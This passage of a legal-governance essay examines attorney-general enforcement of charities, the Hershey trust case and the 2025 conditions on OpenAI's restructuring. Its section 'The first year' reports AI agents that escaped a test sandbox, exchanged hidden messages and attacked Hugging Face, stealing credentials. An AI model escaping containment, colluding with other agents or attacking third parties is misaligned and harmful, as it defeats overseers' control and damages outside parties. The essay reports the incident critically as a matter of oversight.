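An attorney general can sue without owning shares and can usually investigate first, but needs staff to do this work. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, surveyed the state offices that oversee charities and found about 355 lawyers and other staff in 48 jurisdictions. The work took up less than one full-time post in 31% of the jurisdictions, and only 19% had ten or more. Klick and Sitkoff put the assets of American charities at roughly $2.4 trillion in 2008, or nearly $7 billion for each of those 355 staff.

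Most attorney general offices do not concentrate on how boards interpret their missions. Lott and colleagues interviewed 39 of these offices, and 62% named fundraising abuses as a common area of enforcement, while 36% named governance. This priority is sensible because a fundraiser who lies to donors is easier to catch than a board that has drifted from its mission. The offices also learn about such drift late. About four in ten attorneys general require charities to tell them about mergers, but only 14% require notice when a charity amends its articles, which is how OpenAI rewrote its purpose in 2020.

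Attorneys general also do much of their enforcement privately. Nearly all the offices correspond with charities about problems, and 85% resolve some matters informally. Publicity can frighten donors away from the charity an office is trying to protect, so a private letter is often the better remedy. Court records therefore understate how much attorneys general do, but by an unknown amount, because the survey did not cover how often they took action.

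The survey data are from 2013 and 2014, and newer work has mostly reanalysed them. A 2018 conference paper, *Regulation of the Charitable Sector*, found that offices with more staff carried out a wider range of enforcement. The Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* noted that the data do not cover the strength or amount of that enforcement.

### The attorney general and the chocolate company

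Attorneys general can also act for reasons that have little to do with a charity's purpose. Milton Hershey and his wife founded a school for orphan boys in 1909, in the Pennsylvania town he had built around his chocolate factory. In 1918 he gave the school's trust most of his fortune, including control of the company. By 2002 the trust was worth $5.8 billion, more than half of it in Hershey stock that carried 77% of the company's votes.

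In July 2002 the press reported that the trustees planned to sell the company and spread the money over other investments. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news. The trustees had a good case for selling, because a decline in one company could have hurt the school badly, and the trust deed left investments to them. According to press reports, the Attorney General's office had urged them the previous December to diversify. But people in the town protested, and the Attorney General, Mike Fisher, was running for governor. He asked a court to stop the sale, arguing that it would lead to layoffs and plant closings. PLANSPONSOR's *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale* (2002) quoted him asking for "a hard look" at the effect on the Hershey community.

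In an opinion attached to the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002), Judge Warren Morgan barred the trustees from committing to a sale until he had heard the whole case. He held that an attorney general may ask whether a trustee's act is "inimical to the public interest" even if the trust deed authorises it. He relied mainly on the likely harm to the company's workers and the township.

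Some of his other reasons were closer to the trust's purpose. Hershey had kept control of the company all his life, the school already had more income than it needed, and Pennsylvania did not oblige older trusts to diversify. The trustees gave up the sale on 17 September. The next day the appeals court upheld the injunction, without deciding whether an attorney general can block an otherwise lawful sale to protect the public. Morgan later treated the injunction as moot but, as PLANSPONSOR reported, told the trust to go to the Attorney General before considering another sale.

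In *Holt*, an attorney general had cited the public interest to justify letting trustees depart from their charity's purpose, and the court held that this was the wrong test. Fisher cited it to stop trustees who had a strong argument that they were serving their charity's purpose, because the deed was for the benefit of needy children, not the chocolate workers.

Klick and Sitkoff estimated the cost of the intervention with an event study, which compares a share price's movement on the day of some news with the movement expected from the market that day. News of the sale raised Hershey's value by more than 25% beyond what the market explained, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They calculated that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million and all the shareholders together about $2.7 billion. The trust's loss was roughly $67,000 for each resident of the town.

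The study covers one company and a few days of trading, though the researchers ran several checks designed for that problem. Their figure for the trust is more persuasive than their further claim that society as a whole was worse off. They accept that the price may have risen because investors expected a buyer to overpay, in which case the shareholders' gain would have been the buyer's loss. Some of the gain might also have come from the layoffs Fisher predicted. The trust would have received the money in either case.

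It is less clear how much the children lost. The school had no more pupils in 2005 than in 1963, and its managers told a court in 1999 that the trust's accumulated income was more than sufficient. Another $850 million would have helped children only if the trustees had used it to teach more of them or to teach them better.

Nobody can prove that Fisher acted for votes. When motives are mixed, Lord Sumption's test asks whether the decision would have been the same without the improper one, which is as hard to answer about an attorney general as about a director. But Fisher's office had reportedly encouraged diversification before the campaign, and he fought this sale during it. In Hershey, the local economy gave an attorney general a reason to sue, but it would more likely discourage one from suing a company like OpenAI, which employs many people in California.

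The school's alumni association had complained for years about how the trustees ran the school, and some of its complaints had led to an investigation by the Attorney General. But when the association went to court, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held unanimously in *In re Milton Hershey School* (2006) that it had no standing. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Alumni Denied Right to Challenge School* (2007), attorneys general from several other states had urged that result. They may have wanted to protect charities from endless litigation, but they were also protecting their own exclusive power to bring such cases.

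### Why there are so few cases

The first decision on directors' duties under the PBC statute, *Drakes Landing*, came when the statute was thirteen years old, and it concerned the stockholders' financial interests. Delaware courts seem never to have decided a claim that a PBC's directors neglected its mission.

An optimist would say that directors mostly behave. Founders choose the form because they believe in it, and lawyers advise boards to consider every interest. A pessimist would say that hardly anyone is able to sue. The number of cases cannot settle the argument. Suppose there are 1,000 companies with a stated mission:

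| | Directors who break their duty | Share of those whom someone sues | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1%, or 10 boards | One in two | 5 |
| Pessimist | 20%, or 200 boards | One in forty | 5 |

People who could sue may also hold back because they expect to lose. The MPower plaintiffs owned far more stock than the threshold requires and still lost at the first stage. The test is so lenient toward directors that a sensible stockholder might not sue even over a real breach.

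A breach can last a long time before anyone sues. Committees at Sibley Memorial Hospital sat idle for more than a decade, and Fred Kirby was his foundation's only member for more than a decade too. These boards are not a fair sample, because we know about them only through lawsuits.

Reporting on the mission is a better test, because checking whether a report exists requires no judgment about the mission. The law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for the reports of early benefit corporations in several states and found in 2015 that fewer than one in ten had complied. This is weak evidence that the firms neglected their missions, since many were tiny and may not have known about the duty. It is stronger evidence that directors can ignore a plain duty when nobody enforces it. Outsiders cannot easily repeat this search in Delaware, where a PBC does not have to make its stockholder report public.

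Researchers could distinguish the two readings better by studying a change in who can sue than by counting cases. In the example, if new plaintiffs meant that a breach led to a suit half the time, the optimist would still expect 5 suits and the pessimist 100. Researchers could compare states before and after they gave donors standing, or PBCs before and after a stock-market listing lowered the threshold for suing to $2 million. They would also have to look at how the suits ended, since easier standing attracts bad claims too. Listing also brings new investors and pressures, so a rise in suits after it would not all be due to the lower threshold.

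A state could get a cleaner picture of breaches by picking 200 charities at random each year and reading their minutes, accounts and conflict disclosures, which would reveal breaches that no plaintiff had noticed. But most of the state offices had fewer than three full-time staff in 2014, and an office that size could not audit nearly that many. For a charity with a purpose like OpenAI's, auditors could count undisclosed conflicts and committees that never met, but they would have no agreed way to count departures from the mission.

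## Can the mission be turned into rules a court can apply?

Auditors can count undisclosed conflicts of interest because people broadly agree on what one is. To count departures from a mission, they would need equally definite rules. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated such rules with OpenAI.

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC with ordinary shares, and the attorney general of either Delaware or California could have sued to stop it. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024, when OpenAI still planned to remove the nonprofit from control. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with California's Rob Bonta. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge after the two pressed it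 to. Bonta's office signed a memorandum with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. Her office explained that Delaware's Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity".

After the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and staff and other investors the rest. The Foundation also holds all the "Class N" shares, which give it the right to appoint the company's directors.

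### What each condition asks of a judge

The two states attached nearly the same conditions. The table gives the main ones, with their clause numbers in the California Attorney General's memorandum.

| Clause | Condition | What a judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 | The Foundation's directors further the mission | What serves the mission |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | Whether the issue was one of safety or security, and what the directors considered |
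| 10 | The chair of the Safety and Security Committee sits only on the Foundation's board and may observe the company's | Which boards he sits on, and what papers he received |
| 11 | The committee may require safety measures, including a halt to a release | Whether the committee gave an order, and whether the company obeyed |
| 13 | The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | What the Foundation's board determined, since its view prevails |
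| 14 | Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Which boards the director sits on |
| 15 | Most of the company's directors are independent | What the company's board determined about them |
| 17 | The company publishes a report at least once a year showing progress toward the mission | Whether it published one, and whether the contents show progress |
| 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of certain changes | When it gave notice, and of what |

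### Seats, dates and notices

Conditions about board seats and dates are the easiest to enforce, but a judge may still have to interpret them. California's clause 14 required "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the deal, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. But if "current" meant someone who was a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count. Delaware asked only for two directors who are not on the company's board, and he clearly qualifies as one. A judge would probably find that he meets California's clause too, and could do so without deciding what benefits humanity.

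Under clause 19, the Foundation must notify the Attorney General before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice does not count. The Attorney General can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but he has no veto. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Foundation's Class N shares, and with them its power to appoint the company's directors. If the board decided to do so, the Attorney General would have 21 days to prepare an ordinary charity-law case about whether giving up control betrayed the purpose. A judge would face the question that the California court answered about a hospital in *Queen of Angels*, but with a much vaguer purpose to interpret.

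The list does not include a change to the nonprofit's own purpose. But clause 3 requires the company's mission to be identical to the nonprofit's, so the Foundation would have to either change both, which requires notice, or change only its own and break clause 3.

Under clause 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum applies only to the Attorney General and the nonprofit, so members of the public probably cannot sue under it. The two parties can end it at any time by written agreement, and it sets no penalties. A judge could order OpenAI to send a missing notice or fill an empty seat, but an order to follow clause 8 would achieve little once the product was on the market.

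### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI (2024) formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, with Altman as one of its first four members. The committee has since gained more power. Clause 9 keeps it under the Foundation and requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under clause 11, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Christiano joined the committee when he joined the board.

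Suppose the committee told the company in the invented case to wait three months, and the company released the product anyway. A judge would need only the order and the release date to see that the company had disobeyed. If the committee had approved the release, clause 11 would not help the plaintiff, because it gives the committee a power but no duty to use it. An attorney general would have to argue that the committee's members had broken their general duty to the mission, and a judge would normally defer to the members unless they had been grossly careless or dishonest or had a conflict of interest.

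The committee might also know too little to object. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. At the *Musk* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Yet under clause 13, if the Foundation and the company disagree about what resources the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the company must provide them without charge. So if the committee lacks engineers, the Foundation's board has either not asked for them or not insisted on getting them.

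Clause 15 also leaves a decision to a board, and the result is worse. An independent director must have no relationship or interest that could compromise his judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board". Adam D'Angelo, whom OpenAI calls independent, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, he also held shares in the chip company Cerebras when it signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, about two months after the memorandum. A judge could ask whether the board had considered these ties honestly, but under the wording of clause 15 she could not easily replace the board's view of his independence with her own.

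### The mission-only clause

Clause 8, the most ambitious condition, requires the company's charter to make directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. On those issues they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", so the balancing duty does not apply in the usual way.

Before the restructuring, OpenAI had a broader rule. The operating agreement of its for-profit arm put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit in every kind of decision. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) asked the attorneys general to require the same of the new company. It explained that the nonprofit's power to appoint directors was not enough, because a PBC director chosen by the nonprofit has the same balancing duty as one chosen by investors. If she puts profit first, the nonprofit can replace her, but her successor will have the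 same duty and may reach the same answer. Michael Dorff, who later defended the PBC as a first step, signed the letter.

The rule the attorneys general obtained covers only safety and security. In its November 2025 assessment, Not For Private Gain called the restructuring a substantial improvement on the original plan, but regretted that the rule did not cover other subjects on which making money can conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

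OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. The experts in the invented case asked for safety tests, so the directors could hardly deny that the decision involved safety. They could more easily call a product's price or the size of the testing team a business matter, although halving that team is a decision about safety. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract that defines the committee's approval right and to say whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

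Another difficulty is that the clause makes the mission the only consideration without making it any clearer. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version does not mention safety. But Delaware's announcement describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. A judge could also consult OpenAI's Charter, because both states' conditions describe it as stating the principles for carrying out the mission. The Charter's commitment to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI would be useful evidence of what the mission means. According to Not For Private Gain, however, that commitment does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

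Directors can also treat money as a means to the mission. They cannot release a product early because stockholders want higher returns. But they may believe that the company needs a higher value to raise capital, and needs capital to stay ahead of competitors who would serve the mission worse. OpenAI made a similar argument to Bonta in 2025. One answer is in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which quotes Greg Brockman as saying, "The true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity", whoever builds it. On that reading, staying ahead of competitors serves the mission only if OpenAI would handle AGI better than they would. A judge could require the directors to show that they had considered this, but could hardly decide it for them.

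### Which standard of review would apply?

No Delaware court seems to have ruled on a clause like this, so the standard of review is unsettled. An investor could also challenge the clause's validity. Delaware allows a charter to limit directors' powers only if the limit does not conflict with state law, and section 365(a) requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit. The memorandum addresses this objection by tying the clause to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets a charter change how directors manage a company. That answer is reasonable, but the attorneys general's acceptance of the clause does not bind a court.

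Even if the clause is valid, directors could invoke the safe harbor in section 365(b), which protects informed and disinterested directors when a decision involves the balance. They could argue that every important decision at a PBC involves the balance, and that the charter has only fixed the weights in advance by putting all the weight on the mission. If a court agreed, they would be protected, as the committee in *Drakes Landing* was. The better argument is probably that the safe harbor does not apply, because directors who may consider only one interest have nothing to balance. A plaintiff could add that the safe harbor covers only fiduciary duties. Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract and do not defer to directors on what it means, so she could ask a judge to enforce the clause directly.

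Without the safe harbor, courts would apply the business judgment rule by default. The clause would change how that rule works, because a director who votes for the money would be violating the charter. If she knows this, she is consciously disregarding a duty. The Delaware Supreme Court called that bad faith in the Disney case, and a charter cannot free her from damages for bad faith.

A judge might also choose enhanced scrutiny, since even directors without a conflict have reasons to avoid delay when their company is preparing to list its shares. Cook suggested something similar for the sale of a PBC, but there is little support for extending it to product decisions.

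Clause 8 may also affect who can sue. The ownership threshold in section 367 applies to suits over the balancing duty. If clause 8 replaces that duty on safety questions, a stockholder who owns too few shares to meet the threshold could argue that it does not apply to her.

### The release decision under clause 8

In Version A of the invented case, where no director owns shares, the email about the $8 billion is close to an admission of breach under clause 8. A judge who accepted that the decision was about safety could find a breach without deciding when the company should have released the product.

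Without the email, the plaintiff is in much the same position as before. The directors say that early access benefits humanity, and the judge has to accept this if it is rational. The clause limits which reasons the directors may have, so enforcing it depends on evidence of what their reasons were. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to insist that the Safety and Security Committee record its reasons when it makes each important decision. A judge could at least compare such a record with the experts' request, which she can't usefully do with the directors' one sentence in the minutes.

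In Version B, four of the seven directors each gain $8 million through their shares, and the result depends on whether that gain counts as a conflict. Section 365(c) provides that shares alone do not create a conflict over the balance. If there is no balance, that protection may not apply. The plaintiff could then argue that on this question the four serve only the mission, as a charity's directors do, and must prove entire fairness. The four would reply that they gain only what every stockholder gains, which section 144 does not treat as a conflict. The directors' argument fits the statutes better, but the plaintiff's better fits the purpose of clause 8, since the attorneys general wanted to keep stockholders' interests out of these decisions. A company could avoid the uncertainty by barring directors with shares from voting on safety questions.

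### The first year

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from the technical reports. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

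Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with clause 8 because of this and other incidents. The evidence for that charge seems weak. Clause 8 governs what the company's directors and the committee's members consider, and as far as anyone outside knows, employees made these decisions. A careless employee may also not have been thinking about profit. The incident is better evidence of poor oversight, which an attorney general would challenge under the directors' general duties. She would want to know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, and OpenAI has not disclosed that.

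California's Attorney General is investigating the incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Neither attorney general seems to have gone to court over the 2025 conditions. By early September, OpenAI had not published its first annual report on the mission, which was due by late October. The best evidence so far that the arrangement works is Kolter's testimony about the committee's two formal requests for delay, which became public only because Musk had sued over something else.

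Supporters of the deal can fairly point out that a year is a short time. Jennings described the commitments as requiring "primacy for safety and security", and Bonta's office can meet the company's senior managers every quarter. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) praised the agreement for keeping "a non-profit focusing on Americans' best interests" in control while leaving the company free to compete. Coons's version differs from the actual mission, which concerns all of humanity, but a judge could find that directors who understood the mission as he did acted in good faith.

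Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written before the deal, took a harsher view and argued that the nonprofit's control had been only formal since at least November 2023. Kolter's testimony counts against the strongest version of this criticism, but the two boards overlap so heavily that it is hard to tell the Foundation's control from the company's own decisions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer "by externally verifiable behavior and results". Courts need the same kind of evidence, but so far most of the evidence on clause 8 is private.

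### Rules a company writes for itself

A company can also turn its mission into rules by publishing specific promises that the law enforces. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a developer fails to follow its published safety framework. If the company in the invented case had promised to complete its experts' tests before every release, the judge would need only the promise, the test records and the release date to decide whether the company had kept the promise.

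But a company that may have to pay for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and with European rules. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the second weaker:

- The older policy commits OpenAI to stop developing a model further once it reaches critical capabilities in certain fields. The newer one does not include this.
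- Under the older policy, OpenAI works with outside testers. Under the newer one, it "may solicit and obtain input".
- The older policy covers models that OpenAI uses internally. The newer one mostly covers models it releases.

The penalty is also small. In the invented case, it is $1 million, one eight-thousandth of what the company gains from early release. A legislature could raise the penalty and set minimum requirements for frameworks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself asked California's governor for stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

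Definite rules also become outdated. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and 17 months later it still had no safeguards for models with critical capabilities, though OpenAI had decided that its new Astra model might have such capabilities. A company that followed the document to the letter would have had no instructions for its most dangerous product. Businesses that need certainty sometimes add a fallback. Under its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until someone verified that AGI had arrived or until 2030, whichever came first, according to Fortune (2025). The rights would therefore end in 2030 even if nobody could agree on whether AGI existed. A safety rule could similarly require an outside test every six months, whether or not the company thinks a threshold is near.

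### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic has relied more on choosing the right people. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that these shares would let the Trust elect three of Anthropic's five directors eight months after the company raised $6 billion, or from 24 May 2027 if that came sooner. Ordinary investors would elect one director, and holders of common stock, mostly founders and staff, would elect the other. The chapter, written in early 2025, calculated that the Trust would gain its majority by the end of that year. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. By early 2025, two had left and not been replaced.

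| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The Trust elects three of five |
| Who can change the arrangement | The Foundation's board, after 21 days' notice to the Attorney General for the main changes | Large majorities of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic said when it announced the Trust in 2023 |
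| Who can enforce it | The attorneys general and, for the charter, stockholders | The company and groups of stockholders with enough stock, held for long enough |

The OpenAI Foundation does not fully control who sits on the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove directors, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, such a vote would have been difficult without the Foundation in October 2025. The other stockholders owned 74%, so nine-tenths of their shares would have had to vote for removal. Without Microsoft's 27%, they had only 47%.

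OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety than directors of an ordinary PBC, and a public official can enforce the conditions behind it, but nearly the same people run the charity and the company. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board, but the directors they elect have the ordinary PBC balancing duty, unless the charter adds something stricter. That duty protects directors whether they vote for release or delay.

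Research on foundations that own companies does not clearly favour either model. The chapter cites evidence that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers protects the mission, which counts in Anthropic's favour. Other studies suggest that such companies do well when the foundation's directors see themselves as owners, and trustees with one-year terms may not see themselves that way. Most of these foundations are European and own long-established businesses, so the comparison is loose.

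### Amoral drift

The chapter's main objection applies to both companies. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call public companies' tendency to abandon their social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose a company spends money to keep a river clean, and a bidder offers a higher price for its shares because he plans to stop the spending. Each stockholder may prefer a clean river, but her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she sells. Directors who expect such a bid may start polluting first to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

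Founders usually respond by protecting the board from stockholders. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did this and left themselves open to pressure from "superstakeholders", meaning irreplaceable staff and suppliers with valuable stakes in the company. In early 2024 an employee share sale valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft supplied both money and computing power, and Altman had once said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. A mission-only clause binds neither staff nor Microsoft, and together they could threaten the company's existence when the board dismissed Altman.

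The chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened inside OpenAI can only be speculative. It relies heavily on that one week in November 2023 and was published before the attorneys general imposed their conditions. Nobody pushed back on Kolter's two requests for delay, which suggests that directors can refuse the company something without a revolt. But a delay of unknown length hurts staff much less than losing their chief executive just before a share sale. Cancelling a finished product, or honouring the Charter's promise to stop competing, would be a harder test.

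The chapter suggests tying employees' shares to safety, so that they receive fewer if the company has accidents. Someone must then measure safety, and the chapter argues for an outside referee because the board might itself drift from the mission. Shares that staff receive after three years also do little to discourage risks that appear after ten years.

The chapter also suggests unusual kinds of debt. With one kind of bond, the company need not repay the money if it meets its social goals. Another pays low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The chapter warns that too few investors might buy such bonds.

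Such bonds would, however, give the mission a plaintiff, which most missions lack. A bondholder who gets his money back only if the company has failed in its mission would watch it closely and could afford a lawyer. Because he would have to prove the failure to a judge, nobody would sensibly lend on a promise as vague as benefiting all of humanity. A bondholder would want the bond to require something like an outside safety test before every release.
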